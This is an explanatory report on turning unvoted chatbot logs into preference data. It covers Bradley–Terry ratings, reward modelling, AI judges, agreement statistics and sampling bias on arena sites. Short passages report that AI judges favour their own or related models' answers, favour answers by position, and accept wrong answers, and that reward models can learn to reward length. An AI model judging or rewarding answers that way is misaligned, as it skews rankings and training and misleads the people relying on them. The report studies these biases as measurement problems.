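# Using AI labels to derive preference judgements from chatbot conversations that carry no votes

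## Votes, preference pairs and model rankings

Developers rank and train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Chat logs, the stored text of conversations between users and a chatbot, usually contain no such judgements, or any other record of whether an answer was good. Researchers have therefore begun to use AI labels, which are judgements that an AI model, instead of a person, makes about an answer or a pair of answers. It is still unclear how far these labels can replace the user's own choice, and this depends on how they were made and what they are used for.

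A user might ask a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula that converts American dates to European ones, copy the formula it writes, and close the window. The stored text is the same whether the formula worked at once or failed and the user went to ask a colleague.

A battle is a conversation in which two models answer the same prompt side by side. The best-known site for battles is Chatbot Arena, a public website that the research organisation LMSYS launched in 2023 and that is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads the answers from "Model A" and "Model B", and presses one of four buttons to choose A, choose B, declare a tie or reject both answers ("both are bad"). The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. The visitor's recorded choice is a preference vote. A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with a label showing which is preferred.

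Arena also hosts conversations without votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, visitors in Direct Mode talk to a model of their choice and cannot vote. In Side by Side mode, they pick two named models and may vote, but Arena counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous in its public ranking.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, asked voters to compare two answers rather than score each one. They reasoned that a large crowd of strangers would not share a grading standard, but that each of them could say which answer was better. Later evidence from Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, supports this. They followed votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1% over the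 whole period. In 2024, when the site collected most of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. Chen and colleagues explain the difference by proposing that voters reject both answers when even the better one falls short of their expectations, which rise as better chatbots appear. Picking the better of two answers does not depend on those expectations, so a comparison does not change its meaning over a year in the way that a verdict on a single answer can.

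### From votes to ratings

One vote tells very little, and a plain count of wins can mislead, since a model that mostly met weak opponents will have a flattering record. Leaderboards deal with this through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns many pairwise results into one strength score per model. If model i has strength b_i and model j has strength b_j, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_i − b_j)))

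Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. If their strengths differ by 1, the stronger model has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance.

In practice, the statistician starts with the recorded votes and finds the strengths that make them most probable. With two models, the gap in strength can be calculated directly. If i wins 64 votes out of 100, the gap is ln(64/36), or about 0.575. With dozens of models, the statistician fits the strengths to all the results at once, which accounts for the opponents each model faced. Ties need a convention; LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) counts each as half a win and half a loss.

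The site had begun with Elo ratings, the chess system, which adjust both players' scores after every game and so give recent games more weight. LMSYS dropped that method in December 2023. Most chatbots do not improve from one battle to the next as a young chess player does, and the site holds the whole history of votes anyway. It kept the look of chess ratings, though. The usual conversion is

R_i = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × b_i

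Since ln 10 is about 2.303, one unit of strength is about 174 points. The starting figure of 1000 is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every strength changes no prediction. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a platform where people compare AI analyses of their own data, centres its scale on 1500 instead. Only the differences between ratings on the same leaderboard are meaningful, so a rating from one leaderboard can't be compared with a rating from another.

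Suppose one model leads another by 100 points. Dividing the lead by 174 gives a strength gap of about 0.575. The leader should then win about 64% of decisive battles, because 1/(1 + e^−0.575) is about 0.64.

| Lead in points | Win rate of the leader | Win rate if the conversion omits ln 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 57% | 53% |
| 100 | 64% | 56% |
| 200 | 76% | 62% |
| 400 | 91% | 73% |

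The last column is there because the mistake is easy to make. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, describes Arena's conversion as multiplying the coefficients by 400 and adding 1000, with no mention of ln 10. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) interprets Arena's scores that way and gets a 56% win probability for a 100-point lead. The site's founding post, *Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), used the base-10 chess formula, which gives 64%. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a tournament between things that AI models have built, uses the same scale and states that 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1.

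The model also predicts results for pairs that never met. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. This works only if preferences line up along a single scale. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* that the ranking can be biased when preferences form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 64% of the time over equally many battles, the best-fitting strengths are all equal, and the model predicts 50% for three matchups in which the true rate is 64%.

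Even when the formula suits the data, a ranking needs many votes. Arena's policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. Sun and colleagues spent four months collecting 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 finished first, 133.1 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which corresponds to a win rate of 68%. The 95% confidence interval on that lead runs from 72.5 to 195.6 points, or from about 60% to 76%, so the order of the top two is fairly secure but the size of the gap is uncertain. Because of this kind of uncertainty, LMArena, as Arena called itself in 2025, began to print each model's best and worst plausible ranks next to its actual rank.

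An AI judge is a language model prompted to choose the better of two answers or to score one answer. AI labels are appealing here because a judge could have labelled 2,038 pairs without anyone recruiting 779 people. The Bradley–Terry fit would work the same way on its labels as on votes.

### Training on preference pairs

Developers also use preference pairs to train chatbots, so a mistaken label can teach a chatbot to favor the wrong response as well as misplace a model in a ranking.

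The established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow users' requests. Second, they collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which gives an answer a score that predicts human preference. Third, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores each one, and developers adjust the language model towards higher-scoring answers.

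Reward models commonly rest on the Bradley–Terry formula again, with answers in the place of chatbots. If the preferred answer in a pair scores r_w and the rejected one r_l, training adjusts the reward model so as to raise

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_w − r_l)))

across all the pairs. A leaderboard needs only one strength per chatbot. A reward model has to score any answer to any prompt, including prompts that no voter ever saw, and so it has to generalise from whatever regularities the labels contain. If the people or machines behind the labels tended to pick longer answers, the reward model can learn to reward length.

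Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. The method, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, trains the chatbot on the preference pairs themselves, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. What makes this possible is a piece of algebra that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. For a chatbot that maximises its reward while staying close to its starting point, one can recover the reward of an answer from the chatbot's own probabilities: apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, it equals

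β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

where β sets how strongly training holds the chatbot to its starting point. The extra term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. The difference then goes into the Bradley–Terry formula.

This report uses "preference training" for both methods.

Lambert describes preference training as a later stage of building a chatbot, concerned largely with style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correctness directly and don't need an opinion about which answer reads better. Preference labels matter most when no such check exists, which is also when wrong labels are hardest to detect.

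RLHF and DPO both need a prompt, two answers and a label. Neither calculation depends on whether the label came from a person.

### A judge's verdict and a user's reaction

The spreadsheet conversation has no second answer and no verdict. AI models can help in two quite different ways.

One way to derive a preference from a conversation without votes is to get a second answer to the user's question, for instance from another chatbot, and have an AI judge compare the two. The verdict has the same form as a preference vote and can go straight into a ranking or a training set. But the judge is a third party that has only the text of the request. If the user asked for a spreadsheet formula, for example, the judge has to guess whether it works unless it is given the spreadsheet and a way to run the formula. Frauen and colleagues treat this as a missing-data problem: the human verdict may be missing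 for any given prompt and pair of models, but an AI judge can always predict one. They warn that a ranking built directly on these predictions inherits the judge's errors.

The other way is to read the user's reaction. Suppose the user had written back that the formula returned an error instead of closing the window. That message is implicit feedback, which is a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in a user's later messages, as opposed to explicit feedback, which is a deliberate rating such as a vote or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI model can read the complaint and label the earlier answer a failure. The evidence comes from the person who tried the formula, and the AI model only has to interpret it.

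User reactions also have drawbacks as a source of preferences. Users who leave without replying give the AI model nothing to label, and they cannot be assumed to be as satisfied as those who write back. Each label also covers one answer rather than a pair, so a researcher comparing two chatbots has to compare satisfaction rates between two groups of conversations, which may involve different people and questions of different difficulty. The rising expectations that Chen and colleagues measured are another concern, because a complaint, like a "both are bad" vote, depends on what the user expects.

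### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually test either sort of AI label by comparing it with human judgements of the same material. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which two judges, human or AI, give the same verdict. Sun and colleagues had three AI judges assess 500 of their pairs, and the judges matched the users' votes on 66.2%, 66.6% and 67.2% of them.

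Two-thirds sounds respectable until one recalls that a coin would match about half of the votes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the agreement rate expected by chance if each judge kept its usual mix of verdicts but assigned them without looking at the answers. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

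Suppose a user group and an AI judge each choose the left-hand answer in 50 of 100 battles and the right-hand answer in the rest, and they agree on 70 battles. The expected agreement by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. The verdicts in *DSArena* plausibly split about evenly between left and right, because the platform places the two analyses at random. If they do, an agreement rate of 67% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.34.

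The correction for chance matters even more for users' reactions, where one verdict is often much more common than the other. In a hypothetical set of 100 conversations, a human reader marks 10 users as dissatisfied and an AI model also marks 10, but the model finds only 3 of the reader's 10 and misses the other 7. The two agree on those 3 and on 83 satisfied users, an agreement rate of 86%. Chance alone would give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. This is well below the 0.40 for the battles, although the raw agreement is 16 points higher.

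Neither measure shows which way the errors fall, which can matter more for a ranking than how many there are. Suppose users prefer model A to model B in 64 battles out of 100, and two AI judges each agree with the users in 80 of the 100. If the first judge's 20 errors are random, it would give A about 58 wins, which narrows A's lead but keeps A first. If the second judge's 20 errors all turn wins for A into wins for B, it would give A 44 wins and rank B first. Self-preference, an AI judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models, could cause such one-sided errors.

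A similar effect may explain another result in *DSArena*. The three AI judges had almost identical agreement rates, but when Sun and colleagues built a separate leaderboard from each judge's verdicts, the rank correlations with the users' leaderboard were 0.643, 0.538 and 0.455 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). With 500 pairs covering 12 models, each model appears only about 83 times, so part of the difference between these correlations is probably noise.

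## How many conversations carry a vote, and why most do not

Calculating an agreement rate or kappa requires human verdicts to compare with the AI labels, and most chat logs contain few. The share with a verdict depends on the service and on whether one counts prompts, turns or conversations. A prompt is one message from a user, a turn is that message and the chatbot's answer, and a conversation is the whole thread. If someone rates one answer in a ten-turn conversation, the conversation counts as rated even though only a tenth of its turns were.

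### Counts from deployed systems

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports on Cider Chat, a coding assistant in Google's own programming environment that has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for every answer. The study covers nine weeks of use by a sample of 372 developers in spring 2025. They had about 6,300 conversations, with about 36,000 turns, and rated about 200 answers, or 0.6% of turns. The ratings fell in about 120 conversations, or 2%. They were clustered, since 200 ratings scattered at random over the turns would have touched well over 150 conversations. The figures describe fairly regular users, because Nam and colleagues left out anyone with 10 requests or fewer.

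Sites built for comparing chatbots get far more feedback. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected over 24,000 conversations in which two chatbots with web search answered side by side. Users cast around 12,000 votes, about one for every two conversations.

The French government runs its own arena, compar:IA, which opened in October 2024 and whose prompts are 89% French. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that it had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 preference votes by 7 February 2026. The ratio of votes to prompts, 42%, is not a voting rate, because a visitor can send several prompts and then vote once on the whole conversation. A release that compar:IA (2026) dated 19 January holds nearly 400,000 paired conversations, which works out at roughly one and a half prompts each. The 250,000 also seems to include reactions to single messages,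 because the paper's section on data collection gives the same figure for those reactions and votes on whole conversations combined.

The published files allow a better estimate. On Mozilla's data-sharing site, compar:IA lists 379,000 conversations, 127,000 votes and 78,000 reactions, so about 34% of conversations carry a vote. The share with any preference is higher, because the vote file excludes conversations in which the user reacted to individual messages. That share would be 54% if every reaction came from a different conversation, but some users react more than once in a conversation, so the true figure is between 34% and 54%. By mid-2026, compar:IA's files on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, had grown to 410,000 conversations, 149,000 votes and 92,800 reactions, which gives a range of 36% to 59%. A newer compar:IA dataset counts by turn rather than by conversation,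 and has about 208,000 preferences for 675,000 pairs of answers, or 31%.

| Service | Feedback | Unit | Share of units with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cider Chat (Google), 2025 | thumbs | turn | 0.6% |
| Cider Chat (Google), 2025 | thumbs | conversation | 2% |
| compar:IA, newer dataset | preference | turn | 31% |
| compar:IA, mid-2026 files | vote or reaction | conversation | 36–59% |
| Search Arena, 2025 | vote | conversation | about 50% |
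| LMSYS-Chat-1M, 2023 | none published | conversation | 0% |

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) repeats a figure from an earlier paper that only 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Even if it is accurate, this is a share of users and should not be used as a share of turns or conversations. It also means little without a time period, since a person who uses a chatbot for a year has many more chances to vote than one who tries it for an afternoon.

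### One answer, or no reason to stop

Many logs contain no preference votes because the user never had two answers to choose between. WildChat, one of the largest public collections of real conversations, is an example because the service showed one answer at a time. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, describe it as a record of voluntary use of free GPT-based chatbots on Hugging Face. The original release has about a million conversations, and an expanded one adds conversations with newer models.

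Cider Chat's users were in a similar position, except that they could rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Such a rating, like a complaint in a later message, applies to a single answer, so even a service that collected one on every turn would need a further step to produce preference pairs.

Nam and colleagues attribute the rarity of votes to "a fundamental lack of user motivation to interrupt their work". They did not test this explanation, but evidence from the arenas gives it some support. Visitors to compar:IA learn which models wrote the two answers, and see an estimate of the energy used, only after they give feedback. Voting therefore satisfies their curiosity, whereas a developer who rates a coding assistant's answer gets nothing in return at that moment. The difference between 2% of conversations and more than a third is too large for this incentive alone to explain,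 because people go to an arena to compare chatbots but open a coding assistant to finish some code.

In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers to good feedback, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Verifiability matters particularly for votes, because even a willing user has little to report if they cannot tell whether a formula or a legal summary is right. Sharma and colleagues also borrow an idea from organisational psychology, that people give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the time and effort. In a second study, 20 people did one task with ChatGPT and another with a modified interface that helped them express feedback. They gave more and better feedback with the modified interface. The study was small and concerned feedback in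 general rather than the choice between two answers, but it suggests that low feedback rates are partly due to the interface.

A service could require users to vote. Chang and colleagues did this in an experiment with paid workers, who had to rate or compare the answers before asking their next question. Every question in their data therefore has a label, but the data cover only 1,336 tasks, and 27 people completed 80% of them. A commercial chatbot has less freedom to require votes. Chang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that users become less satisfied when a service often asks them for ratings.

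### Votes that exist but do not reach researchers

Sometimes the user did vote, but the data available to researchers omits the vote. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which LMSYS released in 2023, holds a million conversations with 25 models, from 210,000 internet addresses. LMSYS gathered them on Chatbot Arena and on a demonstration site for its own chatbot, Vicuna. The dataset's published limitations include "No human preference annotations". The votes are missing for at least two reasons. Visitors who chatted with a single model had nothing to vote on, and LMSYS withheld the votes that other visitors cast because it wanted to examine their quality first.

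It is also common for votes to be published without the conversations. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) assembled around two million public Chatbot Arena battles from April 2023 to August 2024. About 90% of them recorded only the two models, the winner, and tags for language and type of task, without the prompt or the answers. Those records are enough to fit a Bradley–Terry model, but training a reward model or testing whether an AI judge would have made the same choice requires the text. One of the public files, with 106,000 battles from June to August 2024, did include it.

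Privacy filtering also removes some votes. Before publication, compar:IA uses an AI model to check conversations for personal or sensitive information, and withholds any conversation that contains it from the open dataset, along with its votes and reactions. Termignon and colleagues put the loss at about 5% of conversations. The loss is small but uneven, because someone who pastes in a real letter to a landlord is more likely to trigger the filter than someone who asks for a poem about the sea.

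Developers whose models appear in an arena can see more of its data than the public can, and how much more depends on how their models are hosted. Singh and colleagues describe the arrangements at Chatbot Arena as of April 2025. A developer that served its model through its own API received every prompt the arena sent to that model. A developer whose model ran on someone else's servers had to rely on public data or ask the arena for a sample. The arena's policy allowed developers to request 20% of the data involving their own models, including the votes.

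When a prompt arrives through the API, the company has the prompt and its own model's answer. The visitor votes afterwards on the arena's website, so the API log doesn't include the vote. The API logs of Cohere, an AI company that employed several of the paper's authors, held 567,319 entries from Chatbot Arena. Cohere obtained 43,729 battles, with full conversations, from the arena itself for March 2024 to March 2025. The first number is about 13 times the second, but this is not a voting rate, because the battles were a partial sample and the two collections cover different models and periods. Even so, a company that takes part in the best-known voting site can end up with a large log that has no votes in it.

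Access to the arena's data was also very uneven. Singh and colleagues estimate, from the number of battles each company's models played, that models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic accounted for 62.8% of the data, and 41 fully open-source models together for 8.9%. Companies that tested several unreleased versions at once collected more data. Cohere's own share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one such version to 19.4% with three. Cohere had a stake in the findings because its models competed on the leaderboard, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge.

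An experiment in the same paper suggests why companies would want this data. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small language model, with arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 500 difficult arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% respectively. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% with no arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%, so the gain was specific to the kind of question arena visitors ask.

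### Which conversations get a vote

People choose whether to vote, and their reasons may be related to how they would vote. If the conversations with votes were a random sample of all conversations, a low voting rate would be only a minor problem, because 2% of a million conversations is 20,000, which is plenty for a ranking.

Suppose 1,000 people compare chatbots A and B. Of these, 300 find A clearly better and 100 find B clearly better. The other 600 have only a slight preference and split evenly, so 60% of the whole group prefers A. Suppose also that 60% of the people with a clear preference vote, but only 20% of the rest do. A receives 180 + 60 = 240 votes and B receives 60 + 60 = 120, which gives A 67% of the votes. On the usual rating scale, A would appear to lead by about 120 points when its true lead is about 70. Recruiting ten times as many visitors would narrow the confidence interval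 but would not correct this error.

A still deserves its first place in that example, but it could also have come first without deserving to. If the 600 people with a slight preference had leaned towards B by 400 to 200, the chatbots would be exactly level, and A would still win 61% of the votes.

Reweighting can correct some selection bias of this kind. If people vote less often on long conversations or on those in French, an analyst can give more weight to the votes those conversations do get, because the log records each conversation's length and language. This works only if the voters within each group resemble the non-voters. In the example above, whether people vote depends on how strongly they prefer one answer, which the log doesn't record for non-voters, so reweighting by length or language would not recover the 60%.

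The size of this effect in practice is hard to estimate because few studies directly compare people who rate with people who don't. Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025) draws on data that would allow such a comparison. It uses two samples of American conversations with Bing Copilot, the company's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. One is a uniform sample of about 100,000 conversations, and the other has 100,000 conversations in which the user gave at least one thumbs up or thumbs down. The samples are equal in size by design, so their sizes don't show how often people rate. The researchers warned of potentially "strong selection bias" in which users and tasks receive thumbs, so they based most of their analysis on the uniform sample. This was a sensible precaution against a bias they suspected, but it doesn't show how large the bias is.

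Google's figures give a rough indication of whether people rate answers more often when they react strongly. Nam and colleagues also used an AI model to detect approval or annoyance in each developer's next message. It detected one or the other after about 8% of all answers, but after 32 of the roughly 200 answers rated with a thumb, or about 16%. This difference is what one would expect if ratings over-represent strong reactions, but the counts are small, and a few expressive people could account for much of it.

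Suh and Chang offer less direct evidence. They trained a classifier to tell which dataset a conversation came from, using only the user's messages in English, with any giveaway markers removed. It distinguished LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has no votes, from a set of Arena conversations that all come from voting records with 77.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Some of that accuracy is probably due to time and newer models, because the first dataset dates from 2023 and the second from 2025, and both the chatbots and the public changed a great deal in between. The classifier also reached 62.8% when distinguishing the two releases of WildChat, neither of which involved voting. People who vote may well write differently from people who only chat, but the experiment cannot show how much of the remaining accuracy is due to that difference.

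Who visits a site and what they ask also bias the sample, even before anyone decides whether to vote. Termignon and colleagues believe that compar:IA's visitors are unusually interested in AI, and the site's use in schools and universities adds to the imbalance. Visitors know that compar:IA may publish their prompts, so they are often reluctant to submit confidential work, and some probably write short prompts to test the models rather than do a real task. compar:IA requires no account and collects no ages or professions, which protects visitors and makes it easy to take part, but also means that nobody can reweight the votes to match the French population. At Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so votes from the two dates come from noticeably different groups of users.

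Researchers can check an AI judge against votes only where votes exist. If people skip the vote when two answers seem about equally good, the voted pairs will be easier than the rest, and a judge will look more reliable on them than it would be on the conversations it is supposed to label. The compulsory votes that Chang and colleagues collected are consistent with this. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma-4 31B, predicted the workers' choices from the text barely better than chance, whereas the judges in *DSArena* matched about two-thirds of the votes there. But compulsory voting may be only part of the explanation, because the workers were also asking about subjects they knew little about, and the chatbots made few errors that such a reader would notice.

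## How an AI judge turns a logged conversation into a comparison

An AI judge can label a conversation that no user voted on, as long as there are two answers to the same prompt. In a battle without a vote, both answers are already in the log. WildChat and similar logs hold one answer per prompt, so a researcher has to generate another with a second model. If a researcher has only two separate logs, in which two chatbots answered different people's questions, there are no pairs to judge, and the researcher can compare only the chatbots' average scores.

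When researchers can get two answers to the same prompt, the procedure is much the same everywhere. They select and clean the prompts, obtain two answers to each, ask the judge to compare them in both orders, count inconsistent verdicts as ties, and fit Bradley–Terry scores to the results. Arena-Hard and WildBench, both from 2024, were early examples of this procedure that took their prompts from real logs.

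### Choosing the prompts

Li, Chiang and colleagues built Arena-Hard from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed, such as specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. "Yo, what up my brother" scored zero, while a request for a program that counts the faces in every frame of a video scored seven. Li and colleagues dropped prompts that scored below 6 and topics that averaged below 5, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. They estimated that the scoring cost about $500.

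Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built *WildBench* by cutting the million conversations in WildChat down to 1,024 tasks. They excluded very short and very long queries, toxic conversations, near-duplicates and conversations of more than five turns. They kept only the last conversation from each device so that no heavy user could dominate. Three AI models then rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks. Lin and colleagues discarded those that all three rated easy, and people reviewed the rest. The final set roughly keeps WildChat's mix of task types, whereas coding and debugging make up over 57% of Arena-Hard by the team's count.

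Such heavy filtering makes a short test more informative, because strong and weak models often answer an easy question about equally well. Li and colleagues ranked 20 models on two random sets of 500 Arena prompts and compared the results with the human leaderboard. The rank correlations were 0.65 and 0.73, while Arena-Hard's was 0.95.

The drawback is that the ranking then describes performance on difficult prompts, which are a minority. When GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75,000 Arena prompts on the same seven qualities, only 18% scored 6 or more. To learn which model would better serve the users in a particular log, a researcher should sample that log at random, remove little more than spam, duplicates and private data, and expect to need many more prompts.

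### Getting a second answer

Statisticians can estimate from old logs how a different system would have performed by giving some logged outcomes more weight than others. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that these methods usually assume that nobody can run the new system. But with a language model, generating a new answer is cheap, and trustworthy grading is the expensive part. It therefore makes sense to send the logged prompt to another model and compare the actual answers.

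Comparing a new answer with the logged one can be unfair, however. The original chatbot may have had a search tool or hidden instructions from its operator that the log does not record. Its answer may also be out of date. A reply about the newest phone that was correct in 2023 would look wrong to a judge in 2026. Arena-Hard and WildBench avoid these problems by ignoring the logged answers and collecting new ones from every model. The judge then compares two answers that the user never saw, so the rest of the log cannot show whether the user would have agreed with the judge.

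Longer conversations are harder to regenerate because everything the user writes after the first answer is a reply to the original chatbot. Suppose a user asks for a spreadsheet formula, tries the one chatbot A supplies, and writes back, "That gives an error. My dates are stored as text." If a researcher replaces A's formula with one from chatbot B that works, the user's second message no longer makes sense.

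Arena-Hard avoids this by leaving out multi-turn conversations. WildBench keeps up to four earlier turns exactly as logged and has each model write only the next answer. In the spreadsheet example, both models would receive A's faulty formula and the complaint, and the judge would compare their fixes. This is a fair test of how well a model continues a conversation, but it gives no credit to a model that would have avoided the error.

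Scripted follow-ups are another option. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions with second messages such as "Rewrite your previous response. Start every sentence with the letter A." That instruction works whatever the model wrote first, so each model can continue from its own answer. Real users rarely write follow-ups that would suit any answer. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) has a limit similar to WildBench's. It evaluates the decision at each turn, given the preceding conversation, and does not claim an unbiased estimate of the value of whole conversations.

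In principle, a judge can compare two complete conversations. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, tried this with recorded conversations between strangers, most of them over 25 minutes long. Many models could not process two such conversations at once. On pairs that the participants had rated at least somewhat differently, the best pairwise judge picked the more successful conversation 64.8% of the time, compared with 61.3% for always choosing the longer transcript. Because these conversations were between people, the figures may not apply to chatbot conversations, but length would be a problem there too.

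### What a judge prompt asks for

Arena-Hard's prompt tells the judge to act impartially and to first write its own answer to the user's question. The judge then compares answers A and B with its own, corrects any mistakes, and considers whether each answer is helpful, relevant, concise and, where it matters, creative. It also looks for important information that the answers left out. It ends with one of five verdicts: A or B is significantly better, A or B is slightly better, or the two are about equal.

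Asking the judge to solve the problem first can help it avoid accepting wrong answers. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten maths questions, showing the answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Prompting it to reason step by step reduced the failures to 6, and supplying a reference solution reduced them to 3. Wrong answers could mislead GPT-4 even on an elementary problem that it solved correctly when given the problem by itself.

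WildBench gives the judge a separate checklist of five to ten questions for each task. For example, one user asked for a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with references to ancient Indian history. The judge uses the checklist to check whether the essay is long enough, uses poetic language and includes the references. Two AI models drafted the checklists and people reviewed them. The checklists seem to help a little. When Lin and colleagues removed them from a version of the test that scores single answers, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.925 to 0.905.

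A judge prompt also defines what "better" means. An instruction to favour concise answers may suit most people who want a formula, but a user who was enjoying a long, chatty explanation might have voted for the longer answer. A checklist drawn from the user's request only reduces this problem, because people leave many of their wishes unstated.

A researcher can also have the judge score each answer separately and count the higher-scoring answer as the winner. This is cheaper when there are many models, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Lin and colleagues priced their 1-to-10 scoring at $5 per model, and their pairwise comparisons at three to four times as much. Zheng and colleagues warn that separate scores can miss small differences between two answers, and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

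### Both orders, and what to do with ties

AI judges often favour an answer because of its position. To guard against this, Zheng and colleagues proposed running each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time, and recording a win only if the same answer wins both times.

| Verdict with A shown first | Verdict with B shown first | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A wins |
| B | B | B wins |
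| A | B | tie (the judge chose the first position twice) |
| B | A | tie (the judge chose the second position twice) |
| A or B | tie | tie |
| tie | tie | tie |

The number of ties this produces depends heavily on the judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that three small models gave inconsistent verdicts on 25%, 44% and 76% of 1,120 pairs when the answers were swapped. With the third model, the rule would turn at least three-quarters of the comparisons into ties.

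Showing the judge each pair only once, in random order, takes less computation. Over many pairs, both models then benefit equally from position, although any single label may still be wrong. This is good enough for a ranking but riskier for training, where individual labels matter more.

Arena-Hard compares each model with a baseline on 500 prompts, judging each pair of answers in both orders. It puts all 1,000 verdicts into the fit separately instead of merging the two for each prompt. If the judge picks the answer shown first both times, the model and the baseline get one win each, which has the same effect as two ties that each count as half a win.

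The treatment of ties can change the size of a lead considerably. Suppose A wins 50 of 100 pairs, B wins 20 and 30 are ties. If each tie counts as half a win, A scores 65% and leads by about 108 points on the usual rating scale. If the researcher discards the ties, A has 71% of the wins and leads by about 159 points. Counting a tie as half a win is the more common convention for both AI verdicts and votes, and *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) follows it.

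*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead treats a tie as a separate outcome between a win for one answer and a win for the other. Its model places two cut-offs on the preference scale, and a tie becomes more likely as the preference approaches the range between them. With cut-offs at −0.5 and 0.5, for example, two equally good answers would tie 24% of the time, and answers 2 units apart would tie 11% of the time. The frequency of ties can therefore help estimate how closely matched two chatbots are.

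### From verdicts to scores

Comparing every model with every other is expensive, so Arena-Hard compares each one with a single common opponent, GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The Bradley–Terry model then supplies the comparisons that the judge never made. On the 2024 leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 79.3% against the common opponent, and Claude 3 Opus 60.4%. If these were plain win rates, the two models would be 1.34 and 0.42 units of strength above GPT-4-0314. The difference is 0.92, so the formula predicts that Sonnet would beat Opus 72% of the time. (Arena-Hard gives extra weight to heavy defeats, so its scores are not quite plain win rates.)

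Li and colleagues also offer a version that adjusts for style. They add terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences in length and in the use of headings, bold type and lists, and estimate how much each one affects the verdict. The adjusted score estimates the model's strength if both answers had the same style. In one test, they told Llama 3.1 70B to explain everything in as much detail as possible. This raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without the adjustment, but lowered it from 41.7 to 39.8 with the adjustment. The adjustment also raised Arena-Hard's rank correlation with a human leaderboard, adjusted in the same way, from 0.95 to 0.99. However, the 20 models in that comparison ranged from Vicuna 33B to GPT-4 Turbo, and models that differ so widely are easier to rank than close rivals.

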